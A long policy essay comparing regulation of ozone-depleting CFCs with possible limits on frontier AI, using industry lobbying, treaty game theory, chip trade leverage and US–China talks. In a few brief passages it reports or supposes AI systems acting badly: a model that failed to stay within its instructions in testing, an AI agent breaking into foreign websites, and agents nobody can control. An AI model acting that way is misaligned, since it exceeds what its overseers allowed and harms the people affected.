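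This resembles DuPont's position in 1986, when it supported a common limit but went on selling CFCs. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. He may still sincerely want a limit on all companies, even if his own won't go first. But statements of support are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a limit that reduced its income. DuPont, for example, supported a freeze and then protested when governments proposed deeper cuts.

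Voluntary promises may also change when they become expensive. The news site Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. DuPont kept the wording of its 1975 promise but disputed for 13 years whether the evidence was good enough. A law would have to specify in advance what evidence requires a company to stop and who decides whether that evidence exists.

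Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei. On 15 September he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. This is an argument for leaving the decision to each company. Doing so would let the least cautious company release first.

Two weeks later Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Companies that disagreed about slowing down all signed it, which suggests that it does not require any of them to slow down.

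OpenAI's treatment of one of its own models is better evidence of restraint. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests. The decision presumably reduced OpenAI's sales. But the fault could have embarrassed the company and harmed its customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

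The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own funds to support industry-friendly candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger AI rules. A legislator who hears that "the industry" wants regulation should ask which companies do, and which bills they spend money to support or oppose.

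### When the limited product is the whole business

Halving its CFC sales would have cost DuPont about 1% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, depend on their AI models for nearly everything they sell. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. A ban on their models would put both companies out of business, so they would probably resist it much harder than DuPont resisted the treaty.

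A limit on future training would let the companies go on selling their present models and save them the cost of developing larger ones. If it applied to everyone, it might also protect the leading companies from new competitors, much as meat inspection favoured the biggest packers. Investors would still object, because the companies' high valuations depend on growth.

A company's dependence on a product does not fully predict whether it will support limits on that product. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could survive without selling frontier models, yet Zuckerberg opposed a common slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on such models but asked for national rules or a slower pace. DuPont's record suggests that a company's attitude depends on what it expects to sell under the new rules as well as on what it would lose. Meta may want advanced AI for its other products even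 if it earns little from selling the models.

Maxwell and Briscoe advise governments to find companies that would gain from a regulation and recruit them as allies. In AI, these might include firms that test models, insurers, makers of specialised systems, and any developer that could prove its models safer than its competitors'. No frontier company can prove this yet, but one that could would have the same reason to support strict limits as DuPont had in 1988, because customers would have to buy from it once the cheaper, more dangerous product was off the market.

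## Whether countries gain by restraint when others do not join

AI companies can ask for common limits, but only governments can agree on them with other countries. A government has to consider whether restraint is worthwhile if some other countries don't join. The United States expected to gain from limiting CFCs even if it acted alone. An AI treaty would need little enforcement if countries expected the same from limiting AI, but otherwise its members would have to put countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

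### A treaty as a simple game

The economist Scott Barrett analyses environmental treaties as games, in which each country's gain depends partly on what the others do. In a simple version, N countries each decide whether to cut a harmful activity. Each cut costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of b. If k countries make the cut, each of them gains kb − c, and each of the others gains kb.

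Suppose there are ten countries and a cut costs $5 billion. The table shows one country's gain, in billions of dollars, when each cut is worth $8 billion to every country and when it is worth only $2 billion.

| Other countries that cut | b = 8, country cuts | b = 8, country does not | b = 2, country cuts | b = 2, country does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 43 | 40 | 7 | 10 |
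| 9 | 75 | 72 | 15 | 18 |

Suppose each of N = 10 countries can make a cut that costs it c = $5 billion and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. If b is $8 billion, each country gains $3 billion from its own cut whatever the others do, so all ten cut without a treaty. If b is $2 billion, each country loses $3 billion by cutting whatever the others do, so none of them cuts, although each would gain $15 billion if they all did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever b is less than c but Nb is more. If even Nb is less than c, the cut isn't worth making at all.

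Countries can still be tempted to free-ride after signing a treaty. Barrett points out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that nobody can force a country to join and that members can withdraw. An agreement therefore lasts only if its members would rather stay.

A few countries may still manage this if treaty members make their cuts only as long as the group gains by doing so. If each cut costs the country making it $5 billion and brings every country $2 billion, three members each gain 3 × 2 − 5 = $1 billion. If one leaves, the other two would lose $1 billion each by continuing, so they stop and the country that left gains nothing, which gives all three a reason to stay. But if all ten countries belong, one that leaves is $3 billion better off, because the other nine still gain by continuing.

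In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in games of this kind. Depending on the problem, the maximum ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

### How trade measures change the choice

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade between members and outsiders. To see why this can work, suppose each cut is worth $2 billion to every country. Suppose also that members stop trading certain goods with outsiders, and that each broken trading link costs each of the two countries $1 billion. A country that joins keeps this trade with members but loses it with outsiders.

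| Other countries in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

Once seven others have joined, the country does better by joining too. The game now has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone joins or nobody does, and governments mainly need confidence that enough others will take part. According to lecture slides on a 2016 paper by Barrett, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but coordinate relatively easily.

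Negotiators in Montreal gave governments some of that confidence through Article 16, under which the treaty would take effect only after at least 11 parties, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore did not risk bearing the costs almost alone. In a 2026 blog post that discusses Barrett's work, Jehn explains that the pressure to join increased as the main producers joined, because countries outside the treaty then had almost nowhere to buy the chemicals.

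Money also helped bring in developing countries. India feared becoming dependent on foreign technology, and the Stimson Center reports that the prospect of the Multilateral Fund attracted China. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries were in a strong enough position to have demanded more.

However, threats to stop trading can fail. In the example, every member loses $1 billion for each country that stays out, so members may be reluctant to carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate agreements on individual greenhouse gases instead of one treaty that has to enforce everything.

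### What the United States expected to gain from the ozone treaty

Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. He relies on EPA estimates from the 1980s, which cover only costs and benefits to Americans, in billions of 1985 dollars, compared with having no controls.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
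| No controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Countries carry out the full treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Harrison attributes about $3.5 trillion of benefits to American action alone, but that figure is for the full treaty. The correct figure is about $1.4 trillion. That is still 65 times the cost, so his point that the United States had a selfish reason to act holds.

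The benefits came largely from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than 5 million deaths from it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. Because these projections run so far ahead, the dollar figures depend heavily on the discount rate, and the EPA chose a relatively low one, which gives more weight to future lives. Sunstein also builds on a 1997 Canadian study to estimate the treaty's net benefits for the whole world at about $900 billion by 2060. That is much less than the EPA's figure for the United States alone, though the EPA counted benefits for another century. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 50, they would still have exceeded the cost.

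The forecasts of ozone loss show why the United States wanted a treaty anyway.

| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Countries carry out the full treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American restraint alone would mainly have delayed the damage, because other countries' production was expected to keep growing. The $1.4 trillion benefit came from that delay.

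These estimates influenced the American government's decision. The White House budget office was sceptical of strict controls, while the EPA wanted them. Sunstein reports that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's own estimate of the cost.

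Other governments had less to gain or more to lose. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and European negotiators wanted only a freeze. Skin cancer from ozone loss mostly threatens light-skinned people, so many developing countries had less reason to pay for substitutes. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the rich countries near the poles were the main producers of CFCs and the likely victims of ozone loss. They needed the treaty mainly to keep other countries from taking over the production they gave up.

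This helps explain why experts describe the same problem differently. Barrett (1999) says that protecting the ozone layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma in its basic form, or at least has aspects of one. That fits a country that would cut CFCs only if others did, but not the United States. Some economists go further than Sunstein and claim that the treaty merely recorded what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compare CFC emissions with and without cooperation and reject that view.

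### Why Kyoto went differently

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries. Sunstein thinks it fared worse than the Montreal Protocol mainly because the United States expected to lose from it. Acting alone, the United States would have spent a great deal and gained little. Some of the most influential studies found that it would be worse off even if every party complied. In Barrett's game, Nb is less than c for such a country. Trade measures might have pushed the United States to join such a treaty, but it did not want to help create one.

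The change in Britain's position supports this explanation. Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later campaigned for limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. A general attitude toward environmental treaties cannot explain either country's reversal. American voters also had less to give up to protect the ozone layer. They could easily stop buying spray cans, but burning less fuel would have affected much of their daily lives.

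Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change. If he is right, the American estimates were a poor guide to whether the country should have joined. They could still explain why it didn't, which is all Sunstein claims about them. Sunstein thinks a better climate treaty that included developing countries would be in the world's interest.

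No government has published comparable estimates for an AI treaty. The benefits would depend on the probability of disasters that have never happened, and the costs would depend on inventions that nobody has made. Governments will probably have to decide on much weaker evidence than the EPA had about skin cancer, so their leaders' beliefs about AI will have more influence on the decision.

### When being first is worth more than restraint

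Barrett's simple game leaves out the power over rivals that a country might gain by refusing to join an AI agreement. If nine countries stop making CFCs, the tenth saves the cost of substitutes but gains no power over the others. If one country alone builds a much more capable AI system, it may gain a lasting military and economic lead, which will be larger the more its rivals hold back.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build such a system. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gains 20 points and the other loses 10. If both race and there is no catastrophe, neither gets ahead and both score 0. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, whoever causes it. A catastrophe is somewhat more likely when both race than when only one does, because the work is more hurried.

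The table gives each country's average score.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races, or if both do | Other holds back: hold back | Other holds back: race | Other races: hold back | Other races: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 6% | 0 | 14 | −14.5 | −6 |
| 25%, 30% | 0 | −10 | −32.5 | −30 |
| 50%, 60% | 0 | −40 | −55 | −60 |

At the lowest level of risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gains 8.5 points by racing if its rival races, and 14 if its rival holds back. If one side promises restraint, the other is therefore more tempted to race, so a treaty needs heavy penalties.

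At the middle level of risk, each country wants to hold back if the other does, but to race if it expects the other to race. Both would gladly sign a treaty if each could check what the other was doing. At the highest level of risk, a country should hold back even if its rival races. This resembles the American position on CFCs, except that the country would still face a 50% risk created by its rival.

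The result depends on the scores as well as the probabilities. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, a chance of just under 2% would be enough to make racing alone a bad choice. People who expect AI to kill everyone would consider even 1,000 too small, while those who think the worst likely outcome is a serious but recoverable accident would choose a number much lower than 100.

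Aaron Scher argues that superintelligence would kill its builders too, which places countries in the lower rows of the table. His critics mostly place them in the top row because they expect countries to gain a usable advantage. Both sides can accept the same game and still reach opposite conclusions about a treaty. Better evidence about whether developers can control advanced systems might bring their views closer, but they disagree about more than risk. Two governments that both put the risk at 25% might still race because neither trusted the other.

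Governments might also disagree about whose systems were dangerous. If American leaders thought their own developers were careful and China's were reckless, they could see winning the race as the safer choice. If Chinese leaders thought the reverse, fear of a catastrophe would encourage both countries to go faster.

Restraint is also harder when nobody knows where the danger begins. As Jehn explains, if countries knew exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, they could divide up a safe total, and each would have a strong reason to keep to its share. When the limit is uncertain, each is tempted to assume that it is high. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so a government that wants to keep developing AI can always hope the dangerous level is a little higher.

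### Broughel's lessons from Kyoto

James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, compares the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the climate debate of the 1990s. By AGI he means AI that equals or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of activities. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, adapts a set of questions that the institute's founder, Fred Smith, asked about the Kyoto Protocol:

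1. Is the danger real? For AI, this means asking whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive.
2. How large is the harm? It might be existential, moderate or negligible.
3. Can policy prevent the harm, and at what cost?

Broughel compares prevention, such as bans and licences, with what he calls resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth to help society cope. He warns that a pause might stop careful companies while leaving hostile states and criminals free to continue. If so, a country that restrained itself would make its own position worse, as well as missing the benefit of others' restraint.

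This argument fits the top row of the race game, and it is a valid objection to any pause that covers only some developers. It is less convincing against a treaty that covers all the leading states, because few criminals could train a frontier model themselves. They could steal a model or use one that a company had published, but both become more dangerous if companies keep making more capable models.

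Broughel also counts the scenarios in which each approach is best. Resilience is best in four of the eight, prevention in none, and either might be best in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But three of the four scenarios that favor resilience assume that AGI is impossible, that AGI is harmless, or that policy cannot achieve its aim against a moderate risk. Counting scenarios also gives an unlikely one the same weight as a likely one. Broughel himself accepts strict limits where AI software would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

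His last lesson, that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target without joining the treaty, is doubtful. The target was an average of 7% below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012, but American emissions were above the 1990 level throughout those years, according to the EPA's inventories. Even if emissions had fallen far enough, the cause could have been luck, such as a cleaner fuel becoming cheap. AI developers have no similar commercial reason to make less capable models.

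Broughel draws his lessons from Kyoto without relying on a contrast with Montreal. Lieberman makes that contrast in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, an earlier paper from the same institute, noting that the ozone treaty dealt with one class of chemicals, whereas Kyoto dealt with a by-product of all fossil fuel use. He also claims that the dangers of ozone loss were greatly exaggerated, which is hard to reconcile with later studies of what would have happened without the treaty.

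Kyoto is the better comparison for how widely people use AI and how much they expect to earn from it, but the number of countries involved is closer to the ozone case. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has long worked on climate change, points out that perhaps only a dozen or two states matter for frontier AI. The essay adds that restraint is harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. By Barrett's reasoning, an agreement among a few countries would still fail if each had a great deal to gain by leaving.

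### Could access to chips work like the ozone trade measures?

In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Barrett and others call for narrow, binding climate agreements that use trade measures as the Montreal Protocol did. Such measures are difficult to apply to carbon because, as Jehn notes, nearly everything countries trade involves fossil fuels. Trade measures for AI could target advanced chips, which are a narrower category of goods.

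Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. If the authorities in those three places agreed, they could sell chips only to countries that joined an AI treaty. The effect would depend on the buyer:

| Country | Effect of making chip sales depend on membership |
|---|---|
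| One that wants large data centres but makes no advanced chips | Strong, because it has no comparable supplier |
| China | Weaker, because it makes chips of its own and already faces American export controls |
| The United States | Very weak, because its own companies design the chips and its allies rely on it for defence |

Chips could therefore help the United States and its allies bring smaller countries into a treaty, but they would do much less to bring in China and almost nothing to keep the United States in. In the ozone negotiations, the largest producer was among the countries pushing for limits, so nobody needed a trade threat to persuade it.

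A country that joined the Montreal Protocol regained its trade with the members, but China cannot regain access to advanced chips just by regulating AI well. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 to slow China's military and technological progress. To use chips as leverage, the American government would have to offer to sell China more of them in return for restraint.

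Offering AI chips to countries that join a treaty carries a risk that the ozone treaty avoided. The chips would make a country better able to train a forbidden model if it later left the treaty, whereas importing a substitute for CFCs did not help a new member's refrigerator makers cheat. The seller would need to track the chips, or release them gradually so that it could stop supplies after a violation.

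Members could instead refuse to buy AI services from outsiders. A ban on access to an outsider's chatbot or programming assistant might work, at least for large business customers, but a ban on everything made with the help of AI would not. The Montreal Protocol provided for a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties decided in 1993 that it was not feasible, because the finished products had no trace of the chemical for customs officers to detect.

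China also has ways to retaliate. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September summit between the two countries, the United States is still trying to restore adequate supplies of Chinese rare earths and other critical minerals. Electronics and weapons makers need these materials. An American threat to withhold chips is less credible if China can respond by cutting off minerals that American factories need to keep running.

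Military value makes countries even harder to persuade to join. In the earlier trade example, a country gains $6 billion by joining once the other nine have joined. If it expected a military advantage worth $10 billion from staying out, it would lose $4 billion by joining. Membership would then be worthwhile only if each broken trading link cost the country more than about $1.4 billion, instead of the example's $1 billion. But a larger trade penalty also costs the members more, and many governments would rather accept lower incomes than a weaker army.

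Armed forces also used ozone-depleting chemicals, such as halons for putting out fires. Giving up halons did not leave a country exposed to a rival that had also switched to another extinguisher. But an AI system that could find weaknesses in an enemy's computers would be useful because the enemy had nothing as good. An AI treaty might therefore have to exempt some military uses, or cover only systems that commanders would be afraid to use.

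### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its AI systems may become. President Trump says the priority is to beat China, InfoCom reports. Before the summit, he opposed new rules that might slow development, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary. China stressed keeping advanced systems under human control, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

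These statements do not show how either country would act if the other offered to stop. China can support human control and UN rules without accepting a limit on its own developers. An American refusal to slow down may partly reflect a belief that China would not follow. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns against treating that belief as settled. China refused binding climate targets for years, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries together, though it is still the largest emitter. The change suggests that China will act when it sees an advantage, which in this case was the chance to build a clean energy industry.

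On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for advanced AI. It also announced a channel between the two governments for communicating about serious AI incidents. The announcement did not specify which agencies would run the channel, which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

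*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, quotes several specialists on what might follow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both countries would first have to require their own companies to report incidents. The governments could then agree on when to warn each other, for instance after an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

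Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He said they were still setting up the incident channel and expected to exchange advice on testing models before release. The Sputnik report does not mention a completed round of talks, and it remains unconfirmed whether the planned meeting took place.

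Bessent has also named subjects for later discussion, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. These subjects are promising because neither country gains if a terrorist obtains a pathogen. Even two governments determined to race would benefit from telling each other when a cyberattack was an accident. Agreements on these subjects are much easier to reach than a limit on frontier models, which would require at least one country to give up the chance of a lead.

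## How much evidence and time regulators had

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. They had no proof that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer over any populated place, and scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. The protocol is therefore a good precedent for acting on incomplete evidence. But its negotiators had a theory that laboratories could test, scientists had had 13 years to test it, and the danger grew slowly. Regulators of AI have much less time, and experts do not agree on what evidence would settle their disputes.

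### Forecasts that rose and then fell

Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences made the best-known forecasts. They estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at a constant rate.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, within a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The first estimate appears in Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, written soon after the report. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives 7.5% for 1976 and 16.5% for 1979. The last two come from a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), every 1% of ozone lost lets through about 2% more ultraviolet radiation, so the 1979 forecast implied roughly a third more radiation.

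The 1976 committee thought some regulation of CFCs would almost certainly become necessary, but saw no immediate need for it. It calculated that halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the loss of ozone at any later date by at most a sixth of 1%. Within about two months of the committee's report, three American agencies had begun moving towards bans on CFC sprays, while Japan and most European governments preferred to see more research.

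The forecasts of ozone loss were much less certain than a single percentage suggests. The European Commission (1980) reported that NASA's 1980 range ran from 7.5% to 29.8%, and that this range allowed only for errors in the chemistry. The British government, in a report that Jacobs also describes, doubted that such estimates meant much. The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept measuring reactions more accurately. An official who relied on each new report would have been much more worried in 1979 and hardly worried in 1984, although CFCs were accumulating throughout.

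According to Pielke, some members of Congress used the lower 1982 estimate to argue against regulation. In 1984 the Academy's researchers recommended monitoring ozone through two full sunspot cycles, about 22 years, to learn how much it varied naturally, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*. A government that waited for the results would not have decided until about 2006, ten years after developed countries stopped producing CFCs.

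Regulators would also have had to wait a long time for a measurable loss. The 1976 committee estimated that past releases had destroyed about 0.5% of the world's ozone. Natural fluctuations could reach 5% in either direction, so nobody could have detected a loss that small.

### Why the models missed the ozone hole

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, said in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the scientists had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed too fantastic.

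American and Japanese satellites had been passing over the ozone hole for years. Benedick says that their computers rejected readings far below what the models predicted. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a short blog history, says that the software marked the readings as errors but that they stayed in the archives. The second account fits better, because NASA used its own satellite records to confirm the hole in August 1985.

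The models were wrong about the chemistry too. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, which do not attack ozone. When these react with each other, they release chlorine that destroys ozone. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), a summary of research funded by the CFC makers, describes two studies of this reaction. In the first, a chemist tested it on glass coated with sulphuric acid and found it too slow to matter. A later project planned to measure it in the gas alone, and used large chambers to keep the walls from interfering.

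Above Antarctica, the reaction runs quickly on the surfaces of icy clouds. The effect of surfaces, which the second project was trying to eliminate, was the main thing missing from the models.

Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 parts per billion with no visible effect, and then springtime ozone suddenly collapsed. Years of stable measurements had not shown how close the threshold was.

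### What was known at each decision

When negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in late 1986, 30 years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone outside Antarctica. Models predicted no global loss for at least 20 more years at existing emission levels. The few available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the ground even showed a decrease.

Susan Solomon's expedition went to Antarctica in August 1986 and found the first direct evidence that chlorine from CFCs was reacting with polar clouds and sunlight, according to Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth*. But Benedick says most scientists still considered the ozone hole an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the theory and might have had a natural cause.

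A larger expedition was under way while the negotiators were in Montreal. Scientists flew a DC-8 airliner and a converted U-2 spy plane over Antarctica and measured ozone and chlorine compounds together. They found much less ozone where there was much more chlorine monoxide. They announced the first results about two weeks after governments signed the treaty, and a scientific conference confirmed the findings in November, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

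It was still unclear whether ozone was being lost elsewhere. NASA and other agencies had set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986, with more than 100 scientists. They reanalysed nearly all the existing measurements, rather than just reviewing published papers, and allowed for natural influences such as the sunspot cycle. In March 1988 they reported that average yearly ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 across a broad band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States. For the winter months, the models had predicted a loss of 0.8% to 2.0%, but the measured loss was 2.3% to 6.2%.

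The panel also rejected a more alarming claim, based on data from two satellite instruments, that the world was losing 1% of its ozone every year. Part of each instrument had deteriorated in space, and the original analysis had corrected for this wrongly. The panel included both Rowland and DuPont's Mack McFarland, which made it hard for either side to call the result biased.

The panel held CFCs and related chemicals primarily responsible for the ozone losses over Antarctica. It was more cautious about the northern losses, saying that trace gases, mainly CFCs, might explain them "wholly, or in part". Benedick's statement that the report implicated CFCs "beyond dispute" is therefore true only of Antarctica.

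| Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| American ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978 | Laboratory chemistry, measurements of CFCs and their products in the stratosphere, and a forecast of about 7% |
| Agreement to halve CFCs, 1987 | Forecasts, and a large loss over Antarctica whose cause was unsettled |
| Agreement to end CFC production, 1990 | Chlorine identified as the main cause of the Antarctic hole, and smaller losses measured in the north |

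By July 1989 scientists had found the same ozone-destroying chemistry in the Arctic, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 1989). Governments therefore first limited production without proof, but had it by the time they agreed to a complete ban.

### The campaign to make the science look too uncertain

The CFC industry began campaigning against Molina and Rowland's hypothesis soon after they published it. CFC companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which organised a month-long American speaking tour in 1975 for Richard Scorer, a British scientist who called the two chemists "doomsayers". *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* describes the tour. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a DuPont advertisement that warned against a valuable industry being "hypothesized out of existence". A trade magazine implied that Molina and Rowland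 worked for the Soviet secret service.

The industry's more serious argument was that nobody had proved each step of the theory. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes the atmospheric scientist Harold Schiff, who recalled the industry saying there was no proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they split there, or that the chlorine then destroyed ozone. Researchers could test these claims, and measurements in 1975 and 1976 supported the theory. The forecast in the Academy's 1976 report was devastating for CFC makers, as Skepticblog says of the whole report. But the report also said that a two-year delay would do little harm, which gave them a respectable reason to ask for one.

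The industry then put more weight on the true statement that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected," which DuPont made in 1979, according to the campaign paper *Du Pont*. In June 1985, a month after British scientists announced the ozone hole, the manufacturers' association still wanted "convincing measurements and evaluations, not theory alone" and said there was time to obtain them without significant risk to the population.

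The weakest point in the CFC industry's case was its argument that regulators should wait for measured ozone loss. Loss could be measured only after enough chlorine had built up to cause it, and CFCs released before then would stay in the air for decades, so a regulator who waited would have been accepting some of the damage in advance.

Several things besides the measurements weakened the campaign. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to act on any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. Opponents could not defeat a rule under that law just by showing that doubts remained. Companies selling leaded petrol, by contrast, had kept the burden of proof on their critics for decades.

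The CFC makers also paid for much real research. By June 1985 they had reviewed about 580 proposals and committed $16.9 million to projects, many at universities. When the British government stopped funding the research at Halley Bay, the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead. Benedick thinks the British government stopped for political reasons, because it opposed strict controls. He says the American manufacturers hoped that controls would prove unnecessary but wanted an answer either way. The companies could not easily dismiss evidence that they had asked for and helped to produce.

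Benedick also credits his own side's restraint. He told American negotiators never to exaggerate the science, so that one false claim would not discredit the rest. Some of their opponents in the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped lead President Reagan to support strong controls.

### What action in 1975 would have saved

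Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if governments had restricted CFCs as soon as Molina and Rowland warned about them. One of the authors was McFarland, formerly of DuPont. They worked as follows:

1. They divided past production of each CFC among its uses.
2. From 1975 on, they removed the share that they thought other products or better maintenance could have replaced.
3. They estimated when the remaining CFCs escaped. Sprays release the gas almost at once, while refrigerators and insulating foam hold it for years or decades.
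4. They calculated how much chlorine and bromine would then have reached the stratosphere, and counted bromine more heavily because each atom of it destroys more ozone.

The main assumptions were these:

| Use | Assumed change |
|---|---|
| Spray cans | 97% less CFC from 1975 |
| Insulating foam | 50% less CFC from 1975 |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | HCFC-22 replaces 20% of the CFC-12 from 1980 |
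| CFC-11 and CFC-12 in general | A further cut of 25% through better servicing |

Away from the poles, levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have peaked about 20% lower and returned to their 1980 values about 20 years sooner. Over the poles, the peak would have been about 30% lower, and the Antarctic hole would have disappeared about 25 years earlier than scientists now expect. Because CFCs also trap heat, the world would have avoided emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, or about 16% of actual carbon dioxide emissions in that period.

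Even with these cuts, the ozone hole would still have formed, because chlorine over Antarctica would have reached roughly its 1985 level. Most of the CFCs that first caused the hole were already in the air or inside equipment when Molina and Rowland published.

Willi and colleagues describe their assumptions as conservative and consistent with the technology of the time, but some of their evidence is from much later. The equipment for recycling refrigerant from cars dates from 1989, and German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam in December of that year. Engineers might have managed this sooner under pressure, but nobody can be sure. The result for spray cans is more reliable, since North America had almost stopped using CFCs in them by 1978.

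The study also gives reason to reassess the Academy's 1976 advice. Two more years of research might have done little harm, but governments took 11 years to agree on limits beyond spray cans. The Academy had assumed that harm would increase smoothly with the amount of CFCs, and did not know that there was a threshold over Antarctica. Willi and colleagues do not blame the governments of the time, because the science was in dispute and nobody could estimate the cost of replacements that did not exist.

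### What is established and disputed about AI

The nearest equivalent to the Academy's reports is the International AI Safety Report 2026. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with backing from more than 30 countries. It separates what researchers have observed from what they expect.

| Subject | What the report treats as established | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
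| Biological weapons | Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices | How much this help increases the real danger |
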